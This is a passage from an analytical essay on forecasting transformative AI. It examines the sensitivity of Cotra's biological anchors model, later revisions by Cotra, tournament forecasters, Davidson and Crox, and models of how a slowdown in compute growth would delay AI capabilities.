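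These shifts are larger than some commentary on the forecast implies. In its 2022 explainer, Astral Codex Ten compares Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 1e13, with Cotra's 1e15 and says the difference would delay things by only a few years. For a network anchor, those two orders of magnitude add 6.5 years at the rate Cotra expected and 3.5 at the faster one, so "a few years" is fair at the faster rate but a bit low at Cotra's.

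The medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart in Cotra's own text and five in Epoch AI's summary, which shifts the forecast by 9 to 13 years at the slower rate. The later Astral Codex Ten review nevertheless argues that the choice between horizons matters little next to algorithmic progress, because progress compounds. The review is more convincing when it points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, since keeping only the middle one, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the median. So the median isn't very sensitive to how Cotra spread her weights around that anchor, but it would move a lot if all the weight went to one end.

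### Brain size matters most when growth is slow

The size of the brain and the rate of growth interact. Suppose the gap is 12 orders of magnitude if the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s. At the ends of Carlsmith's range the gap is 3.6 orders smaller or larger, which gives four possible waits:

| Brain's speed | 3.6-fold growth | 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 15 years | 8 years |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 28 years | 15 years |

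A low brain-size estimate with slow compute growth can give the same forecast date as a high estimate with fast growth. If transformative AI arrived in 2035, we couldn't tell from the date alone which combination was correct.

The growth rate may not stay constant either. If it fell to twofold a year, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, each remaining order of magnitude would take 3.3 years. Growth would be about that slow if spending stopped rising while price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improved 1.5-fold. The next table compares steady 10.7-fold annual growth from 2020 with growth that slows from 10.7-fold to twofold after 2030.

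| Brain's speed | Gap in 2020 | Date with steady growth | Date if growth slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | 8.4 orders | 2028 | 2028 |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 12 orders | 2032 | 2036 |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | 15.6 orders | 2035 | 2048 |

These dates illustrate the arithmetic and aren't forecasts. With steady growth, the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range give dates 7 years apart. With the slowdown, the dates are nearly 20 years apart, because compute reaches the low end before growth slows and the high end only afterwards. A precise brain estimate therefore matters more to people who expect a slowdown soon than to people who expect compute to keep growing quickly.

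A complete halt would matter even more, because any requirement above the final level of effective compute would never be met. An error in the requirement could then change the answer from "in a few years" to "never". Cotra's model includes something similar, since each of her three trends eventually flattens out.

### Testing one input at a time, or all of them together

The table of ranges uses the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, which changes one input, holds the others fixed and records how far the forecast moves. This method is easy to check, but its results depend on the values chosen for the other inputs, as the difference between the table's last two columns shows.

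Changing several inputs at once can hide how sensitive a model is to each one. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten changed five inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. It gave the lifetime anchor more weight, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2%, and set the compute requirement to halve every 1.5 years and the price of compute every 3.5 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and the post concluded that the changes "don't really do much".

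But some of those changes worked against each other, so the net shift of 13 years doesn't show that each one was small. Faster algorithmic progress added 0.08 orders of magnitude a year and slower improvement in price-performance removed 0.03, so together they made growth slightly faster. The lower ceiling on spending worked in the opposite direction by cutting the largest possible budget by an order of magnitude.

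Cotra's conservative and aggressive runs moved many inputs in the same direction, which shows how far the forecast can shift but not how likely that shift is. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their pessimistic ends at once unless something connects them.

Simulation deals with this by drawing a random value for every input from its probability distribution, calculating the date, and repeating the process thousands of times. The resulting distribution of dates gives unlikely combinations little weight. A forecaster can then estimate how much each input contributes to the spread, measured by the variance, or average squared distance from the mean. An input's share is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if its true value were known.

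We can split the variance by hand using the four waits in the brain-and-growth table. If all four are equally likely, their mean is 16.6 years and their variance is about 52. Averaged over the two growth rates, the wait is 11.6 years if the brain's speed is 1e13 and 21.6 years if it is 1e17. Both are five years from the mean, so the brain's speed contributes 5² = 25 to the variance, or 48%. The same calculation gives 48% for growth. The remaining 4% comes from the interaction between the two, because a higher brain speed adds more years when growth is slow.

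A rougher method covers all seven inputs in the table of ranges. Each input's approximate share of the forecast's variance is the square of its difference in years, divided by the sum of all seven squares. This assumes that the inputs are independent and that the ranges are about equally likely to contain the true values.

| Input | Share, 3.6-fold growth | Share, 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
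| Horizon length | 29% | 28% |
| Algorithmic progress | 20% | 39% |
| Spending | 26% | 11% |
| Brain's speed | 18% | 18% |
| The other three | 6% | 5% |

The brain's speed accounts for less than a fifth of the uncertainty in both cases, but its share depends on how uncertain the other inputs are. The evidence so far seems to point to horizons of no more than 12 days and algorithmic progress of 2- to 5-fold a year. If the inputs are limited to those ranges, the brain's share rises to about a third at the faster growth rate, even though the uncertainty about its speed is unchanged.

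The inputs may not be independent. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, suggests that algorithmic progress may partly depend on hardware progress. If so, the two would tend to be slow or fast together, and the spread of dates would be wider than in a simulation that draws the inputs independently.

No simulation of this kind includes uncertainty about the model itself or about what counts as transformative AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that rewording a question in surveys of AI researchers can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same. Carlsmith's whole range moves the date by about as much at the slower growth rate.

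### Single values for growth

Cotra used a single curve for each of the three growth trends, so they contribute nothing to the variance of her published forecast. The LessWrong comment objects that the trends are "simply numerical guesses" whose uncertainty is left out of the final result. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, also argues that the model is overconfident because it treats these inputs as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

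Suppose growth might be 0.5, 0.75 or 1 order of magnitude a year. The waiting-time formula then gives 24, 16 or 12 years to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who uses only the middle value gets 16 years and misses the chance that the wait is four years shorter or eight years longer. The average of the three waits is also longer, at about 17.3 years, because slow growth adds more time than equally likely fast growth saves.

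*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* concluded that a properly widened forecast gave its author little reason to change the view he or she held before reading the report, that AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away. A reader replied that adding uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so the argument should have raised the author's probability of advanced AI by 2030. The reader was right that the probability should rise. Cotra's model gave only about an 8% chance by 2030, in large part because it left out growth much faster than her central guess.

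The critics' argument for using a distribution has held up better than the central values they would have chosen, because neither could tell in advance which way the growth inputs were wrong. Both thought Cotra was too optimistic about hardware. The comment gave an 80% chance that she was, because the price of compute had recently been halving about every 3.5 years, compared with the 2.5 she assumed. Cotra knew about the slower trend, but she also considered the longer history of faster progress and an adviser's view that Nvidia's latest chip was a large improvement. Hobbhahn assumed 2.8 years, but withdrew his criticism a year later because he had relied on figures for 32-bit arithmetic, while developers were training models with fewer bits on specialised circuits. Epoch AI more recently estimated that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, which halves the price in about 21 months, faster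 than Cotra assumed.

Hobbhahn's adjusted model also kept single values for growth. He allowed for the missing uncertainty by making his personal forecast wider than the model's. That is better than ignoring it, but we can't tell how much of the extra width comes from each input. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal analysis with full distributions would have shown in 2020 that algorithmic progress was crucial, even though Cotra spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. This seems likely, because in the slower case raising algorithmic progress from 1.32-fold to 3-fold a year cuts the wait from 22 years to 13 with no other change.

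Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models of this kind, with published sensitivity analyses and regular comparisons between predictions and outcomes, as happens in climate modelling and economic forecasting. The comparisons matter because a sensitivity analysis is only as reliable as its input ranges. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a range of 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, it would have seemed to have little effect on the forecast.

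### Is the forecast just Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection, that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. If that price keeps falling for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of training, even a rerun of evolution. On this view, the biology adds little because the hardware trend already implies the conclusion.

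Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. Assuming that computation keeps getting cheaper still leaves open when it will be cheap enough, and the model is used to estimate that date.

A forecaster can ignore a very unlikely event such as a meteor strike but has to choose a number for hardware progress, so the two are poorly matched. How much that number matters depends on the date. In Cotra's model, cheaper hardware supplies about 30% of the growth in effective compute just after 2025, and nearly half once spending reaches its ceiling and can grow only as fast as the economy. Nostalgebraist reported that with no hardware improvement, the model's chance of transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78% to 34%. Hardware improvement therefore accounts for more than half of the probability by 2100, but the remaining 34% suggests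 that the model isn't just a restatement of Moore's law.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that whether compute reaches the most extreme milestones this century depends heavily on the assumption about hardware prices. With the conservative inputs from Cotra's own sensitivity analysis, developers don't get close to having enough compute to rerun evolution by 2100. The comment was responding to Karnofsky, who had written that compute would probably reach some extreme milestones this century, perhaps including a rerun of evolution, and that this didn't depend on so many of the model's assumptions.

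One reader of the comment also doubted that the hardware trend could last. The cost of an advanced chip factory doubles about every four years, and one that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If the world economy doubles every 25 years, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080. Another reader pointed out that each new factory also produces much more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. That helps explain why the trend has lasted so far, but the cost of a factory would still limit it, because chipmakers can't build a fraction of one.

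Moore's law matters much less for dates in the next decade. At the faster growth rate, the whole range for price-performance in the table of ranges shifts the forecast by only a year and a half. Nostalgebraist also complained more broadly that a model with many parts can depend on one or two numbers its author had barely researched, and gave algorithmic progress as a secondary example. Astral Codex Ten rejects the argument about Moore's law but accepts the broader complaint, and says that algorithmic progress turned out to be "where all the action was".

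## What happened when forecasters replaced the original inputs?

Between 2022 and 2025, forecasters put new inputs into Cotra's model, or into a later model that builds on it, and got dates for advanced AI ranging from 2028 to about 2090. By then they could check some of the growth inputs against data, but nobody could check the compute requirement.

### Cotra's own revision

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her whole distribution moved earlier and became somewhat narrower.

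| Probability of transformative AI | Date in 2020 | Date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her estimate of the chance by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. These numbers were her overall judgement, not a new run of the model, and she expected them to be volatile. She changed her mind about several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the ten-year shift each one explains, but she listed her reasons roughly in order of importance.

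The most important change was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough. If human developers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers who made the field ten times faster could build it in one year. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and probably a shorter horizon.

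This changes what the compute requirement refers to. Part of the move to 2040 comes from estimating the date of an easier milestone and assuming that the harder one follows soon afterwards. One reader doubted that assumption because experiments need compute as well as researchers. The reader pointed out that the recent benchmark progress, which was surprisingly fast to Cotra, had mostly come from simple techniques and enormous amounts of compute, and that automating the researchers wouldn't provide that compute.

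Her second reason was that the first transformative models might not have to learn new skills efficiently. She had seen little evidence that training a model to learn efficiently was cheaper than she'd thought, but a model that writes machine-learning code could do without that ability. There is a lot of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it.

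She also gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling a language model to roughly brain size would be enough. A language model's horizon is about one second, while her short-horizon anchor averaged 32 seconds, so this would lower the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Her remaining reasons included rising investment, which she expected to speed up research, and deep learning's continued improvement with scale. In 2020 she had given an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would eventually work.

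The easiest reason to check is a correction to the price of computation. Cotra decided that her figure for 2020, 1e17 FLOP per dollar, was nearly ten times too low. Nvidia's newer A100 chip gave two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100 she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half:

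2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

She did not change the rate of improvement. A single correction of this size shifts her timeline by a little under two years, given the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten attributes to her forecast.

The correction raised her figure for 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. Which figure is right depends on which costs are counted. The original is almost exactly right at the rental prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. The corrected figure is about right for a company that buys an H100 for $26,000, uses it for six years at 50% utilisation and counts no other costs. The figure for a real developer is somewhere between the two.

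Some of her updates were toward later timelines. She was surprised that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models, and after technology shares fell, she thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was a little less likely. Her original spending forecast turned out to be about right.

The Chinchilla result also pushed Cotra towards later dates, because she took the model's size from the brain, and a model of a given size needs more data under the Chinchilla rule. This puzzled a reader, since discovering a more efficient way to train models shouldn't make AI harder to build. The same discovery does make the date earlier for a forecaster who fixes the level of performance instead of the model's size.

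She listed faster algorithmic progress only as a result of more investment and of AI automating some of the research, not as a separate correction. A reader asked whether she still thought the requirement halved every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it halved about every year.

### The tournament's inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet.

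In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the forecasters' answers into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet. The main results use the medians of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each question, not of all 169 participants. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, weights on the anchors and ceiling on spending.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
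|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17, later 3.8e18 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Largest training budget in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for the budget to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Years for the requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| *Probability by 2030* | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
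| *Probability by 2050* | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| *Probability by 2100* | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| *Median date* | 2050 | 2090 | 2065 | After 2100 |

The superforecasters' starting values are for 2024. The last two columns combine the ends of their 90% ranges. Cotra's budget doubling time is 2.5 years, from her spreadsheet, though in her written argument she gives two years until 2040 and slower growth after that.

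With the median inputs, the model's probability is 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Hadshar found that the doubling time for spending contributed most to the delay, followed by the halving time for the price of compute. A budget that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches about $300 million by 2050, compared with around $500 billion at Cotra's ceiling. The smaller budget makes the largest training run that year more than 1,000 times smaller, while the slower fall in prices makes it about nine times smaller.

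The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this did little to bring the date forward. One reason is that Cotra's spreadsheet limits how far better algorithms can reduce each anchor's requirement by 2100, so faster progress reaches the limit sooner but doesn't raise it. The limit is two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for evolution. If the requirement halves every 1.6 years, it reaches the three-order limit after 16 years, compared with 25 years at Cotra's typical rate.

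Hadshar also tested a slower rate, making the same allowance as Cotra for ImageNet being a narrow task. Lengthening the superforecasters' halving time by a factor of 1.7, to 2.72 years, hardly changed the results.

### How the spending forecasts went wrong

Cotra had estimated what a company could afford if it expected to build transformative AI, arrived at $100 billion for a training run in 2040, and worked backwards. Many of the superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. In written explanations that Hadshar quotes, the teams said that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep models small.

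The spending forecast was already too low in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run to date had cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Training Grok 4 in 2025 probably cost at least $600 million, 17 times that forecast. Even with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs, spending doesn't reach $1 billion until about 2050.

Both forecasts of computation per dollar were also too low by 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimate at the time. Cotra's 2022 figure was closer to that estimate, which was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Part of the difference came from the question, which asked for a chip's retail price. But many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available. On one team, five of the eight members used faulty data.

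These errors make 2090 a poor forecast, but the exercise still shows how much the model depends on spending. The date also can't be taken as the superforecasters' own view. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about a ninth of what the model produced from their inputs. That question defined transformative AI as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. They gave a 13% chance by the same date to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly.

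Their direct answers weren't fully consistent either, since they gave 15% growth a lower chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070. But the large gap between 3.75% and 35% suggests they disagreed with something Hadshar had held fixed in the model, such as the compute requirement or the assumption that AI arrives once somebody can afford to train it. No tournament question covered the compute requirement, which *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls a very important driver of the results.

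The experts' inputs gave similar results, though their individual forecasts tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's. Their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% probability by 2050, the only tournament result higher than hers.

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar compared the same answers with the inputs to an Epoch AI model that doesn't start from the brain. The superforecasters' range for algorithmic progress was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, while Epoch AI's was 0.21 to 0.65. The superforecasters therefore looked pessimistic compared with Epoch AI, although their forecast had looked optimistic compared with the input Cotra used only a few years earlier, in 2020.

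### Davidson's model

Cotra's three growth trends don't respond to anything that happens in the model. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a version in 2023 in which they do. He kept the idea of a compute requirement, with a best guess of 1e36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and made two main changes.

First, he linked progress in hardware and software to the money and labour that go into research, with diminishing returns. He assumed that investors recognise what AI could be worth once it can perform about 6% of economic tasks, and that spending then rises sharply. Second, he let AI do part of the research before it can do all of it. His best guess is that training an AI to perform every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to perform 20% of them. Between those points, AI automates more and more of the research, which speeds up further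 progress in AI.

His best-guess run reaches full automation in about 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives the model's median as 2043, ten years earlier than the median for Cotra's.

A critic who examined the model's code found that raising the compute needed for the hardest tasks can lower the compute needed for the first ones. Suppose a forecaster decides that full automation takes 1,000 times as much compute as Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged. The code stretches the whole curve, so the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls more than tenfold. Investors in the model then respond about two and a half years sooner, even though the forecaster learned nothing new about easy tasks.

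### Crox's update

In 2025 John Crox replaced two of Davidson's inputs and reported the effect of each separately. The first was growth in effective compute. Davidson's interactive model started with growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data suggested about 12-fold, combining four- to fivefold growth in training compute with threefold algorithmic progress.

The second was the compute requirement. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 had used about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, with 2022 as the base year, and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He assumed, based on Davidson's work, that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A model at 2.5% would then need about 5.3 more orders of magnitude, which puts full automation at 2e32 FLOP instead of 1e36.

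| Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute requirement | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1e36 FLOP | 2040 |
| 12-fold | 1e36 FLOP | Late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | 2e32 FLOP | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 2e32 FLOP | Late 2028 |

The lower compute requirement alone brought the date forward by eight years, and faster compute growth alone by five to six. Together they brought it forward by 11 to 12 years, less than the sum, because reducing the requirement by an order of magnitude makes less difference to the date when compute grows faster.

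The change to the requirement is also the less certain of the two. Crox had some evidence that 2024's models could do useful research, including METR's tests, in which they did about as well as human researchers given four hours. But he acknowledged that the share of tasks they could automate was hard to ground in evidence, and put it anywhere from 1% to 10%.

The assumed distance between partial and full automation matters more. Crox's conservative scenario starts from 1% and widens the distance from six orders of magnitude to eight, which raises the requirement from 1e33 to 1e35 FLOP. Combined with much slower growth, this delays full automation until about 2035. His aggressive scenario reaches it in 2026 and his central one in 2027 or 2028. He gives 2030 as the mean.

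### Was algorithmic progress to blame?

In a February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's median now looked about 20 years too late. He concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and hardware prices but far too low on algorithmic progress. They had assumed 1.3-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated threefold.

Besides Hernandez and Brown's study, Cotra knew of only one earlier systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress. It covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning, and Paul Christiano's summary of it gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time to allow for slower progress on general tasks.

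That adjustment explains only part of the error. Using Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold rate unchanged would have raised projected growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to about 4.7-fold a year. Effective compute would then have taken 18 years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude instead of 22, still six years longer than at the observed rate. Alexander thinks the study's rate was too low because matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier work has more room for improvement.

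The share of the error that algorithmic progress explains depends on the baseline growth rate. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox puts Davidson's starting rate at 2.5-fold. Cotra's own trends match the 2.5-fold rate after 2025 but average close to 3.6-fold from 2020 to 2034. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute alone also happens to be 3.6-fold a year.

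The next table compares expected and observed growth on a logarithmic scale and shows how much of the difference comes from raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to threefold.

| Baseline | Expected growth | Observed growth | Share of the error from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 76% |
| Crox | 2.5-fold | 12-fold | 53% |
| Cotra after 2025, against recent trends | 2.5-fold | 15-fold | 46% |

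In Alexander's comparison, most of the remainder comes from longer training runs, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. In the last row, the remainder comes mostly from spending. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress is therefore the largest single error in her growth inputs up to 2025, but for later years spending may matter as much.

Alexander also writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but it wouldn't have, because her spreadsheet limits algorithmic improvement. For the medium-horizon anchor, a simplified calculation with Cotra's other inputs gives a date of about 2044. Raising algorithmic progress to threefold a year barely changes that date, since even her slower rate uses up nearly all of the three orders of magnitude of improvement allowed by then. Removing the limit as well brings the date forward to about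 2032.

Threefold progress each year from 2020 to 2026 compounds to a 729-fold improvement, which is almost all of the improvement Cotra allowed this anchor by 2100. Either her limit was much too low, or some of the measured progress doesn't reduce the compute needed for transformative AI. The evidence on distillation and training for benchmarks makes the second explanation plausible for at least part of that progress.

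### A match with current expectations

Alexander says that Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives a date of 2030 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as a person in every area), and that this matches what people now expect. But Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved Crox's result only to late 2034. To get 2030 or earlier, Crox also had to lower the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, based on a guess about how much research AI could already do.

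Alexander's conclusion that the choice of anchors barely mattered holds only if the middle of the distribution stays where it was. Crox moved the middle, and that had a larger effect than correcting the growth rate.

Researchers can measure how fast compute has grown, but they will learn how much compute transformative AI requires only when someone builds it. If the requirement is three orders of magnitude higher than a forecaster thinks, transformative AI would arrive about three years later than forecast at 10.7-fold annual growth, and much later if growth slows. Agreement with other people's forecasts is weak evidence that the requirement is right, because many of those people are extrapolating the same trends in compute and capabilities.

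Experience since 2020 tests only the low end of Cotra's distribution. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. Cotra's original inputs put the largest affordable run at about that level in 2030, when her model gave roughly an 8% chance that it would be enough to train transformative AI. Developers seem to have reached that level about five years early, and the result wasn't transformative. That counts against the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 but gives almost no evidence on whether the right figure is 1e31 or 1e36.

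Alexander acknowledges some of this in the retrospective, noting that AGI doesn't exist yet and leaving open whether averaging the anchors worked as intended or was just lucky. The retrospective also cites a guess by the AI Futures team, another group of forecasters, that AI would have to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. Alexander takes this to mean that the horizons of seconds, hours and years could all be wrong by at least an order of magnitude.

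### Did the answer come before the inputs?

A reader of the retrospective suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, the reader argued, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The reader accused her of ordinary motivated reasoning, not deception, and cited her 2022 revision as evidence. That revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and she attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events in the world.

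Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to choose the input that turned out to matter, because hardly any research on it existed. Even if she had rounded Hernandez and Brown's rate up instead of down, her date would still have been much too late. Alexander had found the suggestion less convincing after looking into the details, and added that people can make the same accusation about any forecast.

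The reader answered that the 2022 revision had brought the date forward by ten years without a direct correction to algorithmic progress, so Cotra must have had other ways to get an earlier date in 2020. Another forecaster recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to a value that seemed more accurate, and getting a median of around 2030. When someone asked whether the forecaster's intuition had come first, the forecaster said that working with the model had changed it.

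Cotra herself wrote that she had an incentive to change her mind slowly, since a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. But she also wrote that most of her friends expected AI soon, and that for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late. She had almost never heard that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said so. The first pressure would have kept her near 2050 and the second would have moved her towards earlier dates, so the direction of her revision doesn't show whether either one affected her original inputs.

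## What if growth in compute slows?

If developers spend less on compute than expected, their training runs will be smaller, which would delay transformative AI. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. An estimate that varies spending but assumes algorithms improve at a fixed rate leaves out this second effect.

To see how large the effect of a slowdown could be, suppose effective compute still has to grow by four orders of magnitude. Training compute is growing 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms are improving threefold a year. Suppose growth in training compute then halves, measured in orders of magnitude, to 1.9-fold a year.

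| Growth in training compute | Wait if algorithms still improve threefold a year | Wait if algorithmic progress slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.9-fold a year | 5.3 years | 7.7 years |

The slowdown adds 1.4 years if the two inputs are independent and nearly four years if they are linked.

### Algorithms that depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the two are closely linked. Their model forecasts METR's time horizon instead of the date of transformative AI. It assumes first that capability depends on effective compute:

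Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon at 50% reliability, C is training compute, A is the efficiency gained from better algorithms, and F is some smooth function. The second assumption is a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast algorithms improve. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

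Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute starts growing faster, algorithmic progress speeds up until the increasing difficulty of finding ideas offsets the faster growth in compute. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At recent rates of growth, this adjustment takes only months.

If training and experiments each use a constant share of a developer's research compute, the two assumptions combine into

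growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect through better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and quote 0.95 for λ/β, so the indirect effect is almost as large as the direct one. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

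If compute stopped growing, algorithms would improve more and more slowly. With the growth rates in the table and λ set at 0.5 for illustration, better algorithms alone would take more than 300 years to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. If algorithms instead kept improving threefold a year, they would close it in 8.4 years.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

According to the first equation, if γ is constant, a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line for models that share the same algorithms, and its slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

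They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models did slightly worse than predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the larger ones less data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. To correct for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error, which raised the share explained to 94.9%.

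This is reasonable evidence for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude, though from only two families. It doesn't test the second equation. The claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress rests on economic theory and on the fact that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at steady rates until 2025. OpenAI's staff also grew quickly over that period, so the matching trends can't show which input was responsible.

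Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They point out that a fall in investment would probably slow hiring too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

### Month-long tasks in 2033 or 2027

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

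The delay is longer at 80% because models reach a given time horizon later at higher reliability, so more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. For the same reason, week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years. That estimate assumes the line stays straight as compute grows. When Whitfill and colleagues added one parameter, estimated from 30 data points, to let the line flatten at high compute, the R-squared rose to 0.972 and the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

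The forecast started from a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months. METR has since used a larger set of tasks and found that they doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. These measurements can't be used to test the effect of a slowdown, because compute isn't projected to slow until 2028.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how new measurements quickly led her to raise her forecast. In January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, whereas doubling every seven months would have given 6.4 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, so this measurement alone doesn't rule out a seven-month doubling time, but by March Cotra expected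 more than 100 hours by the end of 2026.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown would start. The 2033 forecast therefore looks much too late for month-long tasks at 50% reliability, though a slowdown could still delay longer tasks and more reliable work.

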